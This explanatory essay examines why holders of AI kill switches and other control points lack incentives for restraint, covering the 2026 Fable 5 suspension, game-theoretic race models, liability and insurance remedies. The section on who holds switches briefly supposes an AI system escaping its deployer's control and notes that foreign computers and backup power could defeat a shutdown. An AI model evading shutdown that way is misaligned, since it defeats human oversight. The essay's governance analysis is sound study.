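# Why those who control a powerful technology's critical switch have weak incentives for restraint, and how governance could change them

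## What a critical switch is and who holds one

A critical switch is decisive control over a technology, meaning the power to start, continue or stop it, or to cut others off from it. Its holder is the person, firm or government that can work the switch. Restraint means not using a technology, or slowing or limiting it, when the holder could do more. Sometimes the holder gains by pressing on even though restraint would leave everyone better off. Economists, political philosophers and, more recently, researchers in AI governance have tried to explain why this happens and which rules or agreements could change it.

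"Critical switch" is a wider term than "kill switch", the phrase most common in current debate about AI. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji define a kill switch as a way to quickly shut down any process that seems to be contributing to a harmful event. Their examples include refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt the process when conditions turn hazardous. The wider term also covers a refinery owner's decisions about whether to build the refinery, whether to keep it running after a warning, and whom to supply.

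An episode in June 2026 involved all four powers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used the power to start something when it released Fable 5, its most powerful model. US officials then learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. By their account, they asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic continued to offer it. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it stopped both models for everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. On June 30 the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored access worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported.

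An order to deny access to some people therefore cut off all of them. Using the switch also required two parties, since Commerce had the legal authority but only Anthropic controlled the servers. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control over a shutdown its "intervention owner", and note that this may be someone other than the developer.

### Risk and domination

In the June dispute, each side accused the other of a different failure of restraint. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". His complaint was about risk, since the company would keep the revenue while the victims of any cyberattack would bear the damage. Anthropic's complaint was about power. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order came without specific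 details of the security concern, and that any power to block unsafe models should follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A holder can therefore fail at restraint by taking risks that fall on others or by using its control to dominate them.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as a kind of power: one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices whenever it likes and without having to answer for it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this definition to technology companies. Domination doesn't require any actual interference. The stock example is a well-meaning slave owner who leaves his slaves alone on most days but could have them whipped tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a colony that an empire governs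 lightly. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the power by which England could make the American colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

Power matters even when its holder doesn't use it, for two reasons. First, people adjust to it in advance. In Hamilton's example, a slave shapes his conduct to suit his master because he expects trouble otherwise, so the master controls him without stepping in. Second, good treatment that depends on the holder's goodwill lasts only as long as that goodwill. Companies replace their chief executives and voters replace their presidents, and the successors who take over the switch may not share their predecessors' goodwill.

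Some philosophers, including Carter and Kramer, doubt that domination is a separate evil. They think that talk of domination is an obscure way of describing how secure people are from interference, and a kindly master may make them quite secure. Pettit replies that this security can come from improving the master's character or from reducing his power, and that the slave is free only in the second case. The disagreement has little practical effect for a technology whose future holders nobody can name, because anyone unsure how a holder will behave has reason to limit the holder's power on either view.

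An institution can have discretion without dominating anyone. Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion, for example, but the Fed must justify its decisions by publicly known goals. On one account, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it. On a rival account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. Anthropic's demand for a statutory process fits the first account. *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet 2026) ranks protections against powerful governments and companies by strength. The strongest is that the power does not exist, and the next is that counterweights such as courts and regulators check it. In the weakest case, everyone depends on the holder's discretion, as they do when nothing enforces voluntary restraint.

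### Who holds AI's switches at the end of 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, have the most precise control, at least over models they host themselves. Users reach a hosted model over the internet while its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore slow the model down, block one customer or turn it off for everyone. Businesses that deploy models have smaller switches of their own. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Salesforce's MuleSoft makes an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, one AI agent or a whole company account.

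In July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported that in late November Lieu wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers in its lame-duck session, before newly elected members take their seats.

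A developer cannot shut down a copy of its model that runs on someone else's machines. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model for private use, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The licence lets the developer limit what the firm may build and sell, but gives it no way to turn the model off.

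The owners of those machines, cloud providers and data-centre operators, can revoke accounts, disconnect networks or shut down a building. Developers depend on them too. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, and it reportedly showed officials the Fable jailbreak. This switch is blunt, because disconnecting a data centre affects every customer inside, whereas disconnecting one chip affects one job. It also misses many of the places where a dangerous system could run. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced the system.

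Chip makers control what others can start because they can refuse to sell them hardware. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* names only three makers, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the US government already uses this bottleneck to limit China's supply. Refusing a sale doesn't affect chips the buyer already has. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a chip that would run only with valid authorisation, which would let someone shut off hardware after it was sold. Axios still described it as a proposal in September 2026.

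Governments mostly control switches that others own. Under US export law, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the June order was the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model. The legal basis for applying the controls this way is uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks it "far from clear" that using a model remotely counts as an export, and the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under the law.

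Governments can also put pressure on a company through procurement. A blacklisting can cost the company a lot of business, but it doesn't shut down its models. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company under a statute historically reserved for foreign adversaries. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the blacklisting likely to be unlawful retaliation against protected speech.

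Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its electricity quickly enough. Officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Even a successful order might not stop the system, because it could be using computers in another country, and on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. In September, Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in*.

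Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no switch left, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, alter it and pass it on. The newsletter writer adakonig observes in *The Wrong Lever* that open-weight models like Moonshot's Kimi K3 have no owner whom officials can call and no login that someone can revoke, whereas hosted models have both. Officials can still seize one machine or prosecute one user, but nobody can recall the model. A developer who publishes weights therefore uses the power to start the technology in a way that destroys the power to stop it, and a thief who posted stolen weights online would do the same.

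### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

How a holder uses its switch often depends on what it expects another holder to do. In game theory, a payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to an actor, counting everything the actor cares about, which can include other people's welfare. A best reply is the choice that gives an actor its highest payoff, given what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every actor is making a best reply, so none can gain by changing its own choice alone.

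Suppose two holders, A and B, can each restrain or press on. The payoffs below come from two games in *Evolution and the social contract* (Skyrms, 2007), with the choices renamed. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: B restrains | Prisoner's dilemma: B presses on | Stag hunt: B restrains | Stag hunt: B presses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
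| **A presses on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to hold back or press on. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by pressing on. If B presses on, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by pressing on. A does better by pressing on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to press on and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

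The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in each player's payoff for pressing on while the other restrains, which falls from 4 to 2. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint. Pressing on is still the best reply to pressing on, so the game has two equilibria. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can take a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare. Skyrms gives the example of two men sitting side by side in a rowing boat with one oar each, where a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles. If each man instead has a pair of oars, and both are so tired that neither wants to row whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They camp on the wrong shore although both would prefer to be across.

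In a stag hunt, whether A should restrain depends on how much it trusts B to do the same. Let p be the probability that B restrains. Restraint is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A, and pressing on is worth 2, so A should restrain if p is above one half. A needs more trust if it would lose more by restraining alone. In the version in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and hunting stag alone nothing, so a hunter should hunt stag only if he is more than 75% sure that his partner will too.

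Which game the holders are in affects the choice of remedy. In a stag hunt, good evidence that B will restrain is enough to persuade A to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, A learns from that evidence only that pressing on would yield 4 rather than 3, so the payoffs themselves have to change. Repetition is one way to change them. Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma has a 60% chance of leading to another, and each holder restrains until the other first presses on. Lasting mutual restraint is then worth 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5. A holder who presses on from the start gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which comes to 7, so restraint is now the better choice. But if B always presses on, A gets 5 by doing likewise and only 4 by starting with restraint. Repetition has therefore turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which A still needs to trust B. If the chance of another round drops below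 one half, A does better by pressing on from the start even if B would have matched A's restraint.

Good intentions don't guarantee a way out of the dilemma either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the payoffs need not be selfish, and people who rationally pursue any goals can end up worse off by the standard of those goals. Two developers who each believe the world is safer if they are in the lead could face the same payoffs as above.

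### When restraint is the wrong choice

Both games assume that joint restraint (3) is better than jointly pressing on (2). That assumption is false for many technologies. Arnet counts antibiotics and sanitation among the nearly uncontroversial goods, and a holder who withheld them would do harm.

The order against Fable 5 may have been a mistake of this kind. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Sacks said the same jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The public evidence does not settle who was right, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in its own reading. But the officials had skewed incentives too. By Anthropic's count,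 the model had reached hundreds of millions of people, and those users bore most of the harm from losing it, while the officials who gave the order bore very little. One holder can be too quick to stop, and another too slow, because other people bear the consequences of the error. An explanation of either case has to identify where the holder's incentives differ from everyone's interest, and in which direction.

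## Private gains and shared harms

A holder can take too much risk even when it has no rivals, because it may collect a large share of a technology's benefits while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose running a system would earn a company 100 and bring everyone else benefits worth 200, but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with total harm of 50,000. The company can lose at most 2,000, which is everything it owns. It goes ahead because its gain of 100 exceeds its expected loss of 20 (1% of 2,000). For society as a whole, running the system is a net loss, since the expected harm is 500 and the benefits are only 300.

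A holder who thinks this way continues as long as its private gain exceeds the probability of disaster times the harm it would bear. The company in the example would stop only if it put the chance of disaster above 5%, since 5% of 2,000 is 100. Society would stop above 0.6%, so between 0.6% and 5% the company takes a risk that society would refuse. This gap exists whenever a holder's share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. Here the company gets a third of the benefits and bears 4% of the harm.

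The company can also be too cautious. If the system earned it only 10 but brought everyone else 1,000, as a cheap vaccine might, the company would stop because 10 is less than 20, even though society would want it to continue because 1,010 is more than 500.

In the first example, moderate concern for other people would change the company's decision. The company would stop if it gave their gains and losses more than about 29% of the weight it gives its own.

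### When the holder cannot pay

Making the company legally responsible for all 50,000 would not change its decision, because it has only 2,000 to pay with. Lawyers call such a party "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can't lose more than the $100 million.

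The utility may also spend too little on safety once it has built the plant. In the example, suppose the utility could halve the chance of disaster by spending 15 on a safety measure. Expected harm would fall by 250, and the project would become worthwhile for society, with benefits of 300 against costs of 265. But the measure would save the utility only 10 in expected losses, so the utility wouldn't pay for it.

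That result assumes strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a party that took proper care owes nothing. If courts counted the safety measure as proper care, buying it would save the company the whole 20, so it would spend the 15. But a careful company then pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to ask whether it should run the system at all.

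In a disaster that killed everyone, the company's leaders would lose their lives as well as their money. Suppose they value their own lives at 6,000, bringing their total possible loss to 8,000. They would now stop if the chance of disaster were above 1.25%, rather than 5%. They would still accept about twice the risk that society would, because they count only their own deaths rather than everyone's.

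Fear of death restrains a holder even less if the technology might also save the holder's life. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about when to deploy potentially catastrophic AI, concludes that it is rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction, according to the post. For example, suppose a leader will accept a risk of up to 10%, but the leader's system carries a risk of 20%. The leader leaves it off, and nobody is in danger. If a safety technique cut the risk to 8%, the leader would switch the system on and expose everyone to that risk.

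### How much risk is worth taking

Society's limit of 0.6% followed from invented benefits and harms. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) tried to work out the limit for AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. Jones imagines a planner who decides for the whole population. In the model, running the AI for a year raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of human extinction.

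The planner must put a dollar value on a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the planner runs the AI. At a 2% chance, the equivalent loss is 12%, and the planner never turns it on. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but the example shows that a difference of one percentage point, which nobody can currently measure, can reverse the decision.

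At a 1% annual risk of extinction, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. A year of life becomes more valuable relative to a further rise in consumption as people get richer, and how soon it reaches that threshold depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction has reached one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling, the planner stops after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of 4%.

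In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting. A higher number in the first column means that extra consumption loses its value faster.

| Loss of value from extra consumption | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
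| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figure for unlimited consumption is only 7.1% because extra wealth adds little to the value of a year of life. In that row of the table, a year of life today has a value of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver half of the total gain anyway, and few people would accept a high risk of death for the other half. Longer lives are the same kind of good as the lives at stake, so the limits in the last column are much higher.

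These limits are for a planner who counts everyone's losses. A company using the same table but counting only its own losses would go further. Jones also leaves out two reasons for more caution. Safety research during a delay might lower the risk, and many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, whereas the model treats them as equal.

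Jones's planner learns nothing while the AI runs. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add learning and ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. When the disaster arrives, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage worth between one and five times their output for as long as they use the new technology.

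Waiting is useful in this economy because each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. After 20 such years, the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

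In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage it can do grows with its capabilities, as it would if criminals used the same abilities as everyone else. Faster growth then makes a disaster worse. It also makes a short delay matter less, since more of the technology's value lies far in the future. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

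Private firms in the model follow the same rule as the planner, except that they count only the damage they would suffer themselves, so they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order, because the sectors that could do the most harm to society aren't always the ones with the most to lose. For instance, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

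The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Their most debatable assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, the case for early trials in a few sectors is stronger. The model is also of little use for assessing extinction risks, because its gradual approach relies on some sectors being able to stop using the technology after a disaster.

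### The cost of waiting

Withholding a technology for forty years could mean losing many people it would have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes this case about AI far more capable than people. Those who want to halt its development often compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped bring the dangers of such AI to wide attention, compares it to a risky operation on a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

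His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Even if the launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone, they would have an expected 42 years left, so on this reckoning launching lengthens the average life unless the risk is above 97%.

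That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. The calculation also leaves out the most likely alternative to launching now, which is launching later. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. By that crude measure, if a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, it saves more of the people now alive than die during that year.

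When Bostrom models delay, his conclusions become more moderate. He favours launching as soon as possible when the initial risk is low, but when it is higher, the best delay is usually a few years at most. The longest delays make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. That plan works only if whoever controls the system is willing to pause just when it is ready to make money.

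Bostrom's calculations count only people who are alive now. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on an online forum, he warned that he had left out other important considerations, including an analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction. Future generations would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a delay, and he argued in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake. Much of the disagreement over timing is about whether to count those future generations.

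Among people alive today, those who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Jones finds that poor people should accept more risk than rich ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Since the leaders of AI companies are mostly rich, this reasoning suggests they should be more cautious than the average person. But they may want things other than consumption. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as private reasons for speeding up, and these can motivate rich people too.

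Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that delay has real costs and still argues for being able to slow down. He writes that if there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing AI development, then opponents of slowing down are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", giving society the option to stop if the evidence of danger gets stronger. This is compatible with much of Bostrom's argument, because a short pause at the right time also requires the ability to stop.

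### Making the holder pay

Making the holder pay for all the harm it causes can stop harmful projects, but it can also stop worthwhile ones. A company with unlimited assets and strict liability would compare its gain of 100 with the full expected harm of 500, and stop. With the safety measure from the earlier example, it would face costs of 265 against a gain of 100. It would then abandon a project worth 300 to society, because it pays for all the harm and receives only a third of the benefit. It would make the right decision only if someone paid it for the other two thirds.

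Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when those liable for harm have too few assets to pay for it. An insurer covering the full 50,000 would charge at least the expected harm of 500, so the company would have to pay that amount before it started. Few holders would buy that much cover unless the law required it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, for example, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

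Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that is required to carry a $1 billion policy. If its premium doesn't depend on how often it inspects the plant or how well it trains the staff, it may cut back on both, since its own $200 million is no longer at stake. An AI company's insurer would have the same difficulty, and no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If the insurer put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would charge 50 and the company would go ahead.

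A government could instead admit only companies with enough assets to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may exclude some parties who should be allowed to take part. For example, the owner of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses might not have that much money, but could easily afford the plant's expected losses of $100,000. The law can also hold a parent company liable, or threaten managers with prison, which gives them something to lose beyond the firm's money.

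A nuclear accident could cause more harm than any operator could cover, so since 1957 the US Price-Anderson Act has combined insurance for nuclear operators with a cap on what they owe after an accident. Under the current system, reactor owners also share the cost of an accident too large for one plant's policy. This makes more money available than a single operator has, and gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other plants. But the cap recreates the judgment-proof problem by law. An operator with 50,000 in assets and a cap of 2,000 again compares 100 with 20. The best defence of a cap is that operators would otherwise build too little, because they can't charge for all the ways the public benefits from electricity.

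Courts could also award extra damages for near misses. Suppose the fault that might cause the disaster has a 25% chance of causing a small accident first. If the company had to pay 2,000 for the small accident, its expected bill would be 500, equal to the full expected harm from the disaster, and it could afford to pay. But this approach requires a court to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that did not happen, gives companies a strong reason to hide small accidents, and does nothing about a disaster that comes without warning.

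Most of these remedies would not work for a disaster that caused extinction. Nobody would be left to sue, and an insurer would never have to pay a claim, so it would have no reason to charge for the risk. Any payment has to come before the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use of the technology at a rate equal to the expected damage that the user does not bear. A single tax rate for every sector cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so they also consider banning its use in the most dangerous sectors until it has a safer record. Both policies rely on officials to judge the risk, as does giving an outside body the power to block a system.

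### US liability law in 2026

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the Trump administration wanted to enforce AI safety through liability lawsuits rather than new rules. Experts doubted that existing law covers AI agents that cause harm on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflicts over who pays.

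Courts have begun to fill part of the gap by treating AI systems as products, whose makers can be liable for defects. In Garcia v. Character.AI, cited in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would write this approach into statute by classing AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

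Several proposals followed in autumn 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

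Other lawmakers want to protect developers from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield them from liability if they disclose how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

Easier lawsuits would matter most for harms that companies can afford. Suppose the company that gains 100 and owns 2,000 has a system with a 10% chance of causing 1,500 in harm. If victims win compensation half the time, the company expects to pay 75 and goes ahead. If they always win, it expects to pay 150 and stops. For the disaster worth 50,000, the same change raises the company's expected cost from 10 to 20, so it goes ahead either way.

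## Rivals who make caution costly

A company that would stop if it were alone may go ahead when it has a rival. Take the leaders in the earlier example, who gain 100 from running their system and would lose 8,000 in a disaster that killed everyone. If the chance of disaster is 2%, their expected loss is 160, more than they would gain, so they leave the system off. Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar system with the same 2% risk, and whichever system launches first takes the whole market and makes the other irrelevant. If the company holds back, its leaders still face an expected loss of 160, because a disaster at the rival would kill them too. If the company races and has an even chance of coming first, its leaders gain 50 on average and face the same expected loss. Racing leaves them 50 better off, although both companies would prefer that neither launched.

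In that example the risk is the same whoever wins. Usually a holder can lower the risk by working more carefully, but the extra time gives its rival a chance to get ahead.

### How the number of rivals affects risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

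A team gets 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster and 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, μ is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, a team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, because the winning system works half the time, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team gains by changing its level, so the equilibrium has a 50% chance of disaster.

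With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. Adding teams lowers the safety level because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a bigger risk.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that capability can vary twice as much as the safety level.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
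|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is higher when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions if it is far ahead, but cuts them if the second team is close behind.

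These patterns have exceptions. Knowing a rival's capability can lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. More teams can also make the race safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team seldom beats four others.

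The result about information applies to information about capability. The model contains no safety agreements, so it gives no reason to expect that inspectors checking whether rivals keep one would make a race more dangerous.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of coming first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. A seminar abstract, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda, 2026), adds that firms finish at random times and that the chance of disaster depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. A disaster does every firm great harm, but only the winner gets the prize.

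Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race to achieve AGI even though its expected value to each is negative. Suppose the prize is 100, a disaster would cost each firm 100, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With three firms, each expects to gain about 27 from the prize (a third of 80) and lose 20 from disaster, so AGI is worth about 7 to each. With four firms it is worth nothing, and with five, −4.

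Five firms would all be better off if AGI never arrived, but a firm that dropped out while the others continued would still face the loss of 20, which is worse than the −4 it can expect by staying in the race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. The example keeps the risk at 20% for simplicity. In the actual model, the risk rises as the industry splits into more firms, so competition makes AGI less attractive to each firm in two ways.

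Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI's expected arrival forward. It also makes a disaster less likely once AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more likely if there are more.

A plausible explanation is that the firms' attitude to delay reverses at that number. When there are few firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so it wants to avoid delay and has a reason to spend on speed. If the firms have more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so each can put a larger share into safety. When there are many firms, each expects to lose from AGI, so it welcomes delay and has a reason to go slowly. But if all the others have more resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does. Going slowly then delays AGI very little, so the firm puts a larger share into speed.

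A government that limited computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore make AGI more dangerous, even while delaying it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, although fewer firms would then control the switch. A publicly supported project that put safety before speed could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

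Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety. But executives might also support rules because compliance is expensive for smaller competitors, so their support alone doesn't reveal their motive.

### When acceleration is always the better choice

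Governments face a similar choice when they set the pace of a national programme. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice with four quantities in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. In the model, one of the two is certain to develop AGI first. That country gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B, because it can only adopt what its rival has built.

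If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a smaller chance, x. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers dangers such as terrorists misusing AGI, people losing control of it, or great powers going to war over it.

Suppose first that the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Its gain from accelerating is the difference, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. This is the extra chance of coming first, times the advantage of being first, minus the added risk.

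If the rival accelerates, a country that keeps to the baseline expects xA + (1 − x)B − c, and one that accelerates expects 0.5A + 0.5B − c. The cost c is the same in both cases because the rival has already created the risk. The gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's payoffs when the added risk is below 24 and when it is above 24.

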